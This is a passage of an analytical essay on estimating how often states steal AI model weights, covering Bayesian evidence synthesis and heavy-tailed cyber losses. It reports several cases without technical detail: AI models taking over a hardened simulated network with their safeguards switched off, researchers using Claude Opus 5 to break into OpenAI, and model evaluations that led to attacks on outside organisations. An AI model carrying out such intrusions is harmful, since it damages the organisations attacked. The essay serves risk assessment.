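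A group's hazard can fall without any firm becoming safer. Suppose half the firms in a large group have a rate of 0.21 and half have a rate of 0.01. The group's hazard starts at 0.11. After ten years, most of the high-rate firms have had a theft and are no longer counted as at risk, and the hazard among the remaining firms is 0.034.

### The running example with a rising hazard

Suppose the hazard for each of the five developers doubled every year from 2023 to 2026. If it was h in 2023, the expected number of thefts over the four years is

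5 × (h + 2h + 4h + 8h) = 75h

Setting this to 2.996 gives h = 0.04. The upper bound for 2026 is eight times that, or 0.32 thefts per firm-year, compared with 0.15 if the rate is constant. If the hazard doubles again, the bound for 2027 is 0.64. The table shows the bounds for other rates of change.

| Hazard each year, relative to the year before | Upper bound for 2026 | Upper bound for 2027 | One firm, 2027 | At least one of five firms, 2027 |
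|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| The same | 0.15 | 0.15 | 14% | 53% |
| 1.5 times | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% | 85% |
| Double | 0.32 | 0.64 | 47% | 96% |
| Triple | 0.40 | 1.2 | 70% | 99.8% |

The bound for 2026 can't exceed 0.60 however steeply the hazard rises, because 2026 itself included five firm-years without a known theft, but the bound for 2027 has no such limit. If the hazard doubles every year, the 20 firm-years are equivalent to only 4.7 firm-years of evidence about 2027, and the bound for that year is 0.64. If thefts also take two years to discover on average, the bound rises to 1.6, because the years with the highest hazard also have the most undiscovered thefts.

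The clock's start date matters here too. With a Weibull hazard and k = 2, the bound for 2027 is 0.34 if the clock started at the beginning of 2023. If it started ten years earlier, the bound is 0.18, because a hazard that has risen steadily for 14 years grows by a small proportion in the fifteenth.

A Bayesian has to say which year the prior describes. Suppose we use the constrained prior with a mean of 0.02, and the hazard doubles every year. If the 0.02 describes 2027, the clean record lowers it to 0.017. If it describes 2023, perhaps because it comes from older records of comparable firms, the estimate for 2027 is 0.08, nearly five times as high. An insurer who uses an old rate and ignores the trend could therefore charge far too little.

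### What studies of breaches have found

Published studies give some reason to doubt that the hazard of ordinary breaches is constant. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) measured the days between successive breach reports. A constant hazard would give these intervals an exponential distribution, which the data strongly rejected. Clustered attacks also produce uneven intervals, so this doesn't prove that the hazard was rising. The study had too few breaches of each type to model the types separately.

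*Attributing Hacks* (2016) modelled when websites get hacked. It found that a Cox model with effects that stay fixed over time fitted poorly. A model in which the hazard could only rise or stay level did significantly better, but one in which the hazard could move freely severely overfitted, meaning that it fitted chance variation in the data. Such a model is therefore far too flexible for data on five developers with no thefts.

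Ikegami and Kikuchi used incidents at Japanese organisations from 2005 to 2018 to estimate a firm's risk of a data breach, and compared the times between incidents at different kinds of firm. Japan had 443 data breaches in 2018 alone, so they had far more data than an analyst of weight theft has. None of the three studies follows companies with secrets like model weights from a common starting point to a first theft by a state. The studies give reason to check for a trend, but the size of any trend at AI developers has to be estimated from other evidence.

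### Attackers are getting better tools

The best measurements of attack capability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the longest task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends and did so well on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm,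 separately found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI's newest result, from 1 December 2026, concerns Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, well under the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur's attack.

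The test was easier than a real theft because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result doesn't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI still regards the result as a conservative estimate of what the models can do, and sees no evidence that progress will slow (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*).

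Other tests suggest that models have become much better at hacking but still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category. The Hacktron researchers used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI, showing that AI help already works against a developer's live systems.

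Attackers can't always use the newest models, because their makers restrict and monitor them, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without those controls. AISI found that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, and advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Fifteen of the running example's 20 firm-years come from 2023 to 2025.

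None of this converts directly into a hazard, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily succeed twice as often. If the hazard did grow in step with AISI's time horizon, it would rise almost sixfold a year, and the bound for 2027 would be 2.9 thefts per firm-year, which rules out almost nothing. The intruders in the running example are states, and the strongest could already run difficult operations with human specialists. For them, AI probably matters more by making each operation cheaper, and so allowing more of them, than by making new kinds of theft possible. Less capable states may gain more, because they lacked the specialists.

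AI developers have also become more valuable targets. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in early 2025, and by the time the company filed for a stock market listing, CBS News reported that its expected value was above $1 trillion.

### Defences are improving as well

The clearest sign of stronger defences is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next models, partly to protect their weights. In its October 2026 stock market filing, Anthropic warned that such pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A firm would hardly accept those risks for a cosmetic improvement. But the delay also suggests that Anthropic thought its earlier protection was inadequate for its next models, so it is stronger evidence of a lower hazard in 2027 than of a low hazard in 2026.

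Anthropic had been adding protection before that. By March 2025, it had built an in-house security team and announced sweeps of its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

Defenders can use AI too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British officials used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which they then repaired. A government monitoring service also helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If a developer did the same, attackers would have about a sixth of the time to exploit each weakness, which could offset a sixfold rise in the number they find. A second improvement of that size would mean fixing each weakness in little more than a day.

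The evidence suggests that the hazard rose between 2023 and 2026, although nobody has measured how fast. The attackers' gains are better documented than the defenders', and most of the defensive measures with published figures protect governments rather than AI developers. The direction for 2027 is less clear. If the hazard doubled each year up to 2026, and new defences then fully offset a further doubling by attackers, the bound for 2027 would be 0.32 thefts per firm-year, or a 27% chance that a given developer suffers at least one theft that year.

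## Can sources with different biases be combined?

The evidence that the hazard has risen came from simulated networks, repair times and a company's stock market filing, none of which measures how often states steal weights. Most sources on theft likewise cover only one part of the subject, each with its own bias. Bayesian evidence synthesis combines such sources in a single model, in which each informs only the part it can measure.

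### From attempt to public knowledge

A theft enters the public count only if a state attempts it, the attempt succeeds, somebody discovers it and the discovery becomes public. Therefore

expected known thefts = attempts per firm-year × success × detection × disclosure × firm-years

The detection probability is still the share of thefts that anyone ever discovers. The disclosure probability is the share of discovered thefts that become public in enough detail to count.

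Suppose each developer faces two serious attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, victims discover half of the thefts, and half of those become public. The theft rate is 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 per firm-year, so a developer's chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. Over 20 firm-years, we would expect four thefts but only one publicly known theft, and the chance of no publicly known theft is e^(−1), or 37%.

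An analyst who ignored the last two links and reported the usual 95% bound of 0.15 would have ruled out the true rate. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 to account for those links raises the bound to 0.60.

### One model for all four links

In a synthesis, the analyst gives each link a prior and works out how probable each source's data would be for any given values of the links. If the sources are independent, the analyst multiplies these probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to update all the links at once.

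Suppose the analyst thinks each link is equally likely to be half or double its value above. That means one or four attempts a year, a success rate of 0.05 or 0.2, and detection and disclosure probabilities that are each 0.25 or 1. The analyst first adds the clean record, then the results of 20 authorised break-in attempts, four of which succeeded (these figures are also invented).

| | Before any data | After 20 clean firm-years | After adding the tests |
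|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that attempts take the higher value | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| Chance that success takes the higher value | 50% | 31% | 88% |
| Chance that detection takes the higher value | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| Chance that disclosure takes the higher value | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| Annual probability of a theft at one firm | 24% | 14% | 24% |

The clean record lowers the estimates for all four links equally, because it depends only on their product. The tests measure only how often attempts succeed, but they change the estimates for the other links too. If attempts succeed as often as they do in the tests, the clean record probably means that states rarely try, or that thefts go undetected or unannounced.

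Real sources inform the links less directly:

| Source | What it measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident lists | Thefts that passed all four links | They miss hidden and unannounced thefts, and may include false or duplicate reports |
| Court cases | Thefts that prosecutors can prove | They favour insiders whom police can arrest over hackers abroad, and they arrive late |
| Vendors' notices | Intrusions that security companies and suppliers find | They mostly cover the vendor's own customers, and an alarming notice can be good advertising |
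| Insurers' claims | Discovered losses, including some that never become public | They cover only insured firms and losses that the policy pays for |
| Authorised tests | Success, and sometimes detection | Testers mostly publicise successes, and they follow rules that spies ignore |
| Expert judgement | Any link, including attempts, for which there are few data | Experts read the same reports and rarely learn whether they were right |

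Comparing two sources can help estimate a probability that neither source gives alone. For example, if insurers had paid claims for ten thefts at comparable firms, and five of those thefts were public, the probability that a theft at an insured firm becomes public would be about 0.5.

### How epidemiologists did it for influenza

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, health authorities needed to know what share of people with symptoms died. They had fairly good counts of deaths but missed most mild cases. *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) divided the problem into steps and used a different source for each.

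Federal surveys suggested that 42% to 58% of people with symptoms sought medical care. In Milwaukee, which had tested mild cases early on, 25 of 788 confirmed patients went to hospital. New York had tested hospital patients more systematically and recorded 996 of them, along with 53 deaths, nine of which happened outside hospital. The researchers also assumed, as priors, that the authorities had confirmed about 20% to 35% of the patients who sought care and around 90% of the deaths.

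The combined estimate was that 0.048% of people with symptoms died, with a 95% interval from 0.026% to 0.096%. Without the priors on detection, the estimate would have been 0.081%, because missed mild cases make a disease look deadlier than it is.

The researchers then repeated the calculation, taking the denominator from a telephone survey in which about 12% of New Yorkers reported a flu-like illness, rather than working up from confirmed cases. The estimate fell to 0.007%, with an interval from 0.005% to 0.009%. The two intervals don't overlap, although both came from careful models of the same epidemic. Each interval allowed for uncertainty within its model but not for the choice of denominator. Presanis and colleagues thought the survey probably overstated the number of cases, since similar surveys had found about 20% reporting such illness when the city had no known outbreak. They concluded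 that the true value probably lay between the two estimates.

For every 10% of Americans who developed symptoms, the first estimate implied 7,800 to 29,000 deaths and the second 1,500 to 2,700. A planner could still use these estimates to decide how many hospital beds to prepare. An analyst of model weight theft would have less to work with. The epidemiologists had at least some data for every step, but nobody publishes a count of states' attempts to steal model weights, so the analyst would have to rely almost entirely on expert judgement for that step.

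### Putting bias into the model

Analysts often leave out poor sources. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, object that this requires an arbitrary cutoff, discards useful evidence and leaves the biases of the remaining sources uncorrected. They propose estimating each source's bias, subtracting it, and adding the uncertainty about the bias to the uncertainty of the result.

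The assessors first write down the target question, then imagine a perfect version of each study. Differences between the real study and the perfect version are internal biases, and differences between the perfect version and the target question are external biases. For an authorised test of a developer, unreported failures would be an internal bias, and using testers who were not a foreign intelligence service would be an external one.

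Biases can also be additive or proportional. An additive bias would appear even if the true effect were zero, like false reports in an incident list when no state had stolen anything. A proportional bias grows with the true effect, like a list that misses three quarters of all thefts. An incident list with both would show

expected entries = (share of thefts listed × theft rate + rate of false reports) × firm-years

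For each bias, an assessor marks a range that is twice as likely to contain the true value as not, which makes it a 67% range. If a source gives an estimate y with sampling variance s², and the assessors expect an additive bias with mean μ and variance σ², then

adjusted estimate = y − μ

adjusted variance = s² + σ²

Suppose two of 20 authorised tests succeed, a rate of 0.10, and assessors think a state would succeed between one and four times as often. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so the formulas apply. The adjusted success rate is 0.20, with a 67% range from 0.08 to 0.52. If 200 of 2,000 tests had succeeded, the range would still run from 0.10 to 0.40. Running a hundred times as many tests narrows the range only modestly, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much better a state would do.

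Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of an injection that stops some pregnant women from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one was a randomised trial. Before adjustment, the injection appeared to cut the odds of forming antibodies to 0.28 times their usual level, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. Four assessors judged the biases, which took at least two hours per study. After adjustment, the estimate was 0.25, with a wider interval from 0.11 to 0.56, and the variance had almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision. The injection still clearly worked, so adjusting for the biases did not change the decision.

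A simpler method is to give each type of study a fixed weight. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Weights like these reduce a poor source's influence but don't correct its bias. If every incident list misses most thefts, giving the lists half weight still leaves the estimate too low.

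A wide bias range can also effectively exclude a source. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, an assessor who thought studies of adults were irrelevant to children could mark a very wide range, which would give those studies almost no weight. Someone who thinks chip companies' records are irrelevant to AI developers could likewise give them a very wide range, and readers would see how strong that opinion was.

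The method treats the biases of different studies as independent, which is its main weakness. Turner and colleagues expect them to be positively correlated, so the true uncertainty is larger than their intervals show. The problem is worse for weight theft, because incident lists, court cases, vendors' notices and claims all miss the intruders nobody catches, and adding more of these sources wouldn't correct that.

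### When the sources disagree

A conflict check predicts one source's data from all the others. In the first example, the four links predicted one known theft, which gave a count of zero a 37% chance, so there was no conflict. If a panel of experts put attempts at ten a year instead of two, the model would predict five known thefts, and the chance of zero would fall to 0.7%. At least one link would then almost certainly be wrong, but the check wouldn't show which.

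Adding a conflicting source can produce a misleadingly confident answer. In *Synthesising evidence to estimate pandemic (2009) A/H1N1 influenza severity in 2009-2011*, Presanis, Pebody and colleagues (2014) estimated that 11.2% of people in England caught the virus in the first two waves, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 18.9%. They had left out blood samples taken after the second wave, partly because some of the people sampled probably had antibodies from vaccination. When they added the samples as a test, the estimate rose to 28.4% and the interval narrowed to between 26.0% and 30.8%. The estimated death rate among people infected in the second wave fell from 0.009% to 0.0027%.

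Anyone who saw only the second result might have preferred it because it was more precise. Changing the priors, meanwhile, had little effect on the main conclusions. For weight theft too, an analyst should repeat the calculation leaving out one source at a time, and also try different priors.

### What authorised tests can show

Authorised tests are the newest source, and they provide evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is the link that incident records measure worst. The best-documented test is Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that on 23 July 2026 the researchers found a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit it, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way in.

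One of the researchers told CBS News that the work would have taken him two to three months without Claude. With it, the team needed less than three days and spent under $3,000 on the models, according to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026).

The case shows that a small team could get into some of OpenAI's systems at that price, but not how often such attempts succeed, because nobody has published the number that failed. If three teams tried and only Hacktron succeeded, the success rate was about 33%, but if 300 tried, it was 0.3%. Even Hacktron's own work could count as one success in one attempt, or one in two if the failure with the older model counts separately.

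Hacktron's test also stopped at the code repository, so it provides no evidence on whether the team could have gone on to copy weights, the step that matters most here. Bounty rules restrict testers further. InfoCity reports that OpenAI's $6,500 payment covered only the flaw in its login system, because the forum was outside the programme. Testers who looked only where OpenAI offered to pay might have missed the way in.

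To make tests usable in a synthesis, a developer would have to publish:

- every attempt, including the failures, ideally from a register that testers sign before they start
- the testers' skill, time and budget, and the AI models they used
- the access they started with, and any systems or methods that were off limits
- the furthest point each attempt reached, and whether the testers chose to stop there
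- whether staff noticed the intrusion, how long that took, and whether they knew about the test
- the date of each attempt, and any major changes to the defences since.

Some of this could help an attacker, so a developer might give the details to an auditor and publish only the totals.

Developers can count attempts when they want to. Anthropic disclosed that it had run 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations of its models when it reported that a handful had led to attacks on outside organisations (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). That denominator helps estimate how often evaluations lead to such attacks, but not how often outsiders get into Anthropic. The numerator also needs care, because some of the breaches dated back to April and Anthropic discovered them only when it audited its evaluations after the attack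 on Hugging Face.

### From exploits to incidents

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) shows how a company could combine tests with other sources. The model starts with a public scoring system that gives the probability that someone, anywhere, will exploit each known software flaw in the next 30 days. It multiplies this by the probability that the company's own defences fail to stop such an attack.

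The company's experts supply a prior for how often the defences work, and tests update it. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the defences stop k of n attempts, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). For example, experts might start with Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 80%. If the defences then stopped 37 of 40 simulated attacks, the posterior would be Beta(45, 5), with a mean of 90%. The estimated success rate for attacks would then be 10%, as in the first example.

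Shaffer and Voicu keep the expert prior because the company's logs are biased. If a security system detects and stops 70% of attacks but misses the rest, its logs will show a success rate near 100%. Simulated attacks reduce this bias but use only known techniques, so they too overstate how well the defences would work against new ones.

The model then converts each probability P into a daily hazard, −ln(1 − P)/30, and adds the hazards across the company's machines. Adding them assumes that exploits are independent. Fifteen flaws with a 2% chance each would give a 26% chance of at least one exploit, but if all fifteen are in the same component, the true chance may be close to 2%.

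More has to happen before an exploit becomes a theft. As future work, Shaffer and Voicu propose estimating what share of exploits become threats to the company, and what share of those threats cause a loss large enough to count as an incident. The company would start with an industry prior for each share and update it as it investigated its own alerts. It would then use a Poisson process to calculate the annual probability of an incident, which it could compare with its records.

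Most of the uncertainty would come from those shares. In the paper's invented example of a company with about 3,000 machines, five repairs prevent 29 expected exploits a day, or about 10,800 a year. If a developer faced that many exploits and had 0.2 thefts of weights a year, one exploit in 54,000 would end in a theft. A tenfold error in that share would change the estimated theft rate tenfold, and a developer with no known thefts couldn't use its own record to correct the error.

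The framework also covers only flaws that are already public, so it omits stolen passwords, bribed staff, compromised suppliers and flaws that only the attacker knows about. The flaw Hacktron's team used was new at the time, and a capable state would probably use new ones too. The framework is therefore better suited to deciding what to repair first than to estimating how often states steal weights.

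### A long chain of guesses

Critics of evidence synthesis say that multiplying several guesses creates false precision. The 18% in the first example looks like a measurement, although every number used to calculate it was invented. *An evidence synthesis approach to estimating the incidence of symptomatic pertussis infection*, a study of whooping cough in the Netherlands, similarly criticizes multiplying point estimates, because doing so ignores the uncertainty in each one. A full synthesis includes that uncertainty in its final estimate.

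Suppose the analyst is 90% sure of the number of attempts to within a factor of three, and equally sure of the success rate. If the two errors are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the theft rate is uncertain by a factor of 3^√2, or 4.7, and the annual probability of theft ranges from 4% to 61%. If the same optimistic or pessimistic expert supplied both figures, the errors could move together, which would widen the range to between 2% and 83%.

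Complex models can also fail in ways that are hard to see. *A numerically stable algorithm for integrating Bayesian models using Markov melding* reanalysed a version of the English influenza model and found that the obvious way of joining two of its parts was highly unstable. A reader can check a chain of four links by hand, which is a good reason not to add a fifth without data for it.

A better reason to use the chain is that it shows which guess matters most. *Value-of-information* analysis measures how much an estimate or decision would improve if the analyst learned one of the inputs exactly, and *Value of Information* (2017) applies it to a model of HIV prevalence. In the four-link example, the annual probability was 14% after the clean record. Learning the true number of attempts would move it to 9% or 26%, and so would learning the success rate. Learning either the detection or the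 disclosure probability would move it only to 11% or 16%. An analyst who could investigate only one link should therefore choose the number of attempts or the success rate.

That ranking depends on the ranges the analyst chose. If the range for the probability of detection went down to 0.01 instead of 0.25, learning the true value would move the annual probability to 11% or 23%, and a forensic search for old intrusions would be worth much more.

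Some decisions can be made without any of this research. The developer choosing between two security budgets did better with the larger one whenever the annual probability of compromise was above 2.5%. In the original four-link example, even the lowest combination of attempts and success gives 4.9%, so learning more about the links would not change its choice. If it were considering a further upgrade that paid for itself only above 10%, learning that attempts were rare could save it the money, but learning the detection probability would not affect the decision.

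## What do heavy-tailed losses change?

The 2.5% threshold between the developer's two security budgets holds only if a theft of weights costs $1 billion. If a theft cost $200 million, the larger budget would be better only above 12.5%, and if it cost $10 billion, above 0.25%. A tenfold error in the loss therefore affects the choice as much as a tenfold error in the probability. Errors of that size are easy to make because cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total.

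### The tail index

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. For losses X above a minimum u,

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

so the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α). The tail index α sets how fast large losses become rare. At α = 3, a loss ten times as large is a thousandth as likely, but at α = 0.7 it is a fifth as likely.

Suppose two firms are each compromised once every ten years on average, and each compromise costs at least $1 million. If α is 3 for one firm and 0.7 for the other, the first has a one in ten million chance of losing more than $100 million to a compromise in a given year, and the second has a one in 250 chance. An insurer who knew only how often the firms were compromised would charge them the same premium.

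The mean loss is αu/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. We can see why by sorting the losses into bands, from u to 2u, from 2u to 4u and so on. Each band has 2^(−α) times as many losses as the band below, but they are twice as large, so it adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean. These contributions shrink from band to band only if α is above 1. At α = 0.7, each band adds 23% more than the one below. The same argument for squared losses shows that the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

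Losses can have an infinite mean even if every loss is finite. The average of the recorded losses then never settles on a value, because sooner or later a new loss is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

The largest loss also grows with the number of losses. Among n losses, the expected number above x is n(u/x)^α. Setting this to 1 gives the typical largest loss:

x = u × n^(1/α)

| Tail index α | Mean | Variance | Chance that a loss above $1 million exceeds $100 million | Growth of the typical largest loss when n doubles |
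|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Finite | Finite | 0.0001% | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | Finite | Infinite | 0.1% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.7 | Infinite | Infinite | 4% | 2.7 times |
| 0.35 | Infinite | Infinite | 20% | 7.2 times |

Insurers already sort risks by their tail index, α. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) puts α between 2 and 4 for financial risks, between 1.2 and 2 for pandemics, windstorms and floods, and around 1 for earthquakes. Reinsurers offer only limited cover when α is 1 or less.

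### Fitting a tail

Small losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution, so analysts usually fit only the largest ones. The standard method, peaks over threshold, has four steps:

1. Choose a high threshold u and keep only the losses above it.
2. Subtract u from each of these losses to get the excess, y.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. Extreme value theory shows that this curve is a good approximation for a wide range of loss distributions, provided the threshold is high enough.
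4. Multiply the fitted probability of exceeding any larger amount by the rate of losses above u. The result is the rate of losses above that amount.

The generalized Pareto distribution is

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and α is 1/ξ. At zero the tail is exponential, and below zero the losses have a maximum.

Choosing the threshold is hard. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few losses remain. Dacorogna and colleagues use an algorithm that determines the threshold by fitting the whole distribution at once, with a lognormal curve for ordinary losses, a generalized Pareto for extreme ones and an exponential bridge between them.

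The Hill estimator is a quicker way to estimate α. The analyst divides each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest loss, then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The estimate is one divided by that average.

For example, if a sector's five largest losses are $30 million, $9 million, $6 million, $4 million and $3 million, the ratios to the smallest are 10, 3, 2 and 1.33. Their logarithms average 1.10, so the estimate of α is 0.91 and the mean is infinite. Removing only the $30 million loss raises the estimate to 1.44 and makes the mean finite, at about $10 million for losses above $3 million.

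Even if the tail is exactly Pareto, the 95% interval for α from those five losses runs from 0.25 to 2.0. If the estimate is 0.7, an analyst needs about 25 tail losses before the interval excludes 1. The running example has only seven cases under its broadest definition, and none of them is a theft of weights by a state, so there is no tail to fit.

### What the studies found

Most of the evidence concerns breaches of personal data, which researchers often measure by the number of records lost. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found a Pareto tail with α of about 0.7 ± 0.1 for breaches of more than about 70,000 identities. The tail stayed the same although the number of breaches grew explosively until July 2006, and it was similar for businesses, universities, governments and medical institutions.

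Wheatley and colleagues later found that the tail had grown heavier for hacks of American organisations. Their estimate of α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. In their data on all types of breach, one breach accounted for about a fifth of the records lost.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted a lognormal distribution to American data breaches. They found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent, according to the abstract that Schneier reprints in *Are Data Breaches Getting Larger?* Other reports had shown dramatic jumps because they added up breached records by year, and one huge breach can dominate a year's total.

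The choice between these curves matters because a lognormal always has a finite mean. But the two can look almost the same over the range of breaches seen so far. For hacks since 2014, Wheatley and colleagues found that a lognormal and a Pareto cut off at the largest known hack fitted equally well, while a Pareto with no cutoff fitted significantly worse.

The number of records in a breach is also a poor guide to its cost. Wheatley and colleagues cite one study in which cost rises with the number of records to the power 0.76, and another in which the power is 0.3. If the tail index for records is α and cost is proportional to records^γ, the tail index for cost is α/γ. An α of 0.35 then gives a tail index for cost of 0.46 if γ is 0.76, or 1.2 if γ is 0.3, so the mean cost of the same breaches could be infinite in the first case and finite in the second. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related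 Events* found no distinct pattern linking records to losses, which makes both conversions doubtful.

Studies that measure monetary losses directly disagree too. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) found Hill estimates of α typically below 0.5 across incident types and business sectors, which implies an infinite mean. Dacorogna and colleagues found a finite mean in complaints to the French gendarmerie, but a variance so large that it might be infinite. A finite mean with an infinite variance would put α between 1 and 2.

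The difference may come from who the victims were. The gendarmerie mostly serves rural and suburban areas, and the median loss among its complainants was €522. The largest complaint, for about €8 million, made up only 4% of the total. Malavasi and colleagues used a commercial database that draws on news reports, regulators and other public sources, and under 3% of its events had the financial details they needed. If large losses are more likely to be published, the tail in that database will look heavier than the true one.

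The newest estimate is from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. A recent list of cyber catastrophes had only six from the last decade, too few to test the fit of any curve, so they used a language model to search insurance claims for smaller events that had hit at least two organisations. They measured each event by its number of victims and found a tail index of 0.74, though a lognormal distribution fitted at least as well.

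They extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data. They estimate that such an event would happen once every 206 years on average and cause about $200 billion in losses, which they consider manageable for insurers. But when they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the original estimate. The dollar figure is also uncertain, because the costliest event in their data ranked third by number of victims.

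| Study | Data | Period | Measure of size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches, mainly American | 2000 to November 2008 | Identities | α about 0.7 |
| Edwards and colleagues | American breaches | About ten years | Records | Lognormal |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 1,713 American breaches | January 2005 to September 2017 | Records | α of 0.3 to 0.4 for recent hacks; lognormal fits as well as a Pareto with a cutoff |
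| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 losses, mostly American | 2008 to 2020 | Money | α mostly below 0.5 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | 60,985 French complaints | July 2015 to April 2019 | Money | Finite mean |
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 events in insurance claims | 2020 to 2024 | Victims | α of 0.74; lognormal not ruled out |

### Whether a mean can be infinite

An infinite mean would undermine the usual case for insurance. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares three kinds of independent loss. If losses follow a normal distribution, the average of n losses varies less as n grows, which is why insurers want many clients. With a Cauchy distribution, where α is 1, the average varies as much as a single loss. With a Lévy distribution, where α is one half, the spread of the average grows in proportion to n, so each new client makes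 the insurer's position worse.

Real losses have a ceiling, since a thief can't take more records than a company holds and an insurance policy pays no more than its limit. Any ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on where the ceiling is. The table assumes losses of at least $1 million with α = 0.7, and counts any loss above the ceiling as equal to the ceiling. The last column gives the number of independent losses an analyst would need for the average to have a standard error of 10%.

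| Ceiling | Mean loss | Losses needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $11 million | 410 |
| $1 billion | $24 million | 2,000 |
| $10 billion | $50 million | 9,500 |
| $100 billion | $103 million | 46,000 |
| $1 trillion | $208 million | 220,000 |

The median loss is $2.7 million in every row. Each tenfold rise in the ceiling roughly doubles the mean, although hardly any losses come near the ceiling. The mean therefore depends on large losses so rare that an analyst who has seen only a few hundred losses would have seen few, if any, of them.

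Pal and colleagues report a proof that pooling catastrophic losses is ineffective even when the losses have a ceiling. The average of independent losses with a fixed ceiling becomes stable once there are enough of them, so the result can hold only for portfolios that are small relative to the ceiling, as a portfolio of five AI developers certainly would be.

The ceiling argument works best for an insurer, which can write the ceiling into the contract. The expected payout on the earlier $100 million policy depends only on the probability of a claim, whatever the tail looks like. The developer bears the rest of its loss. Its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, but Anthropic may be worth more than $1 trillion. For a government worried about a rival state, the ceiling is even higher and much harder to estimate.

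### From personal data to model weights

Most compromises of AI developers probably cost little. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, malicious data breaches had a mean loss of $22.1 million but a median of $0.5 million. An intruder who reads some of a developer's internal messages may cause a loss closer to the median. A theft of weights could be far more expensive than any of the developers' known compromises, but extrapolating from the tail of a distribution fitted to losses from personal data breaches is a poor way to estimate how much more.

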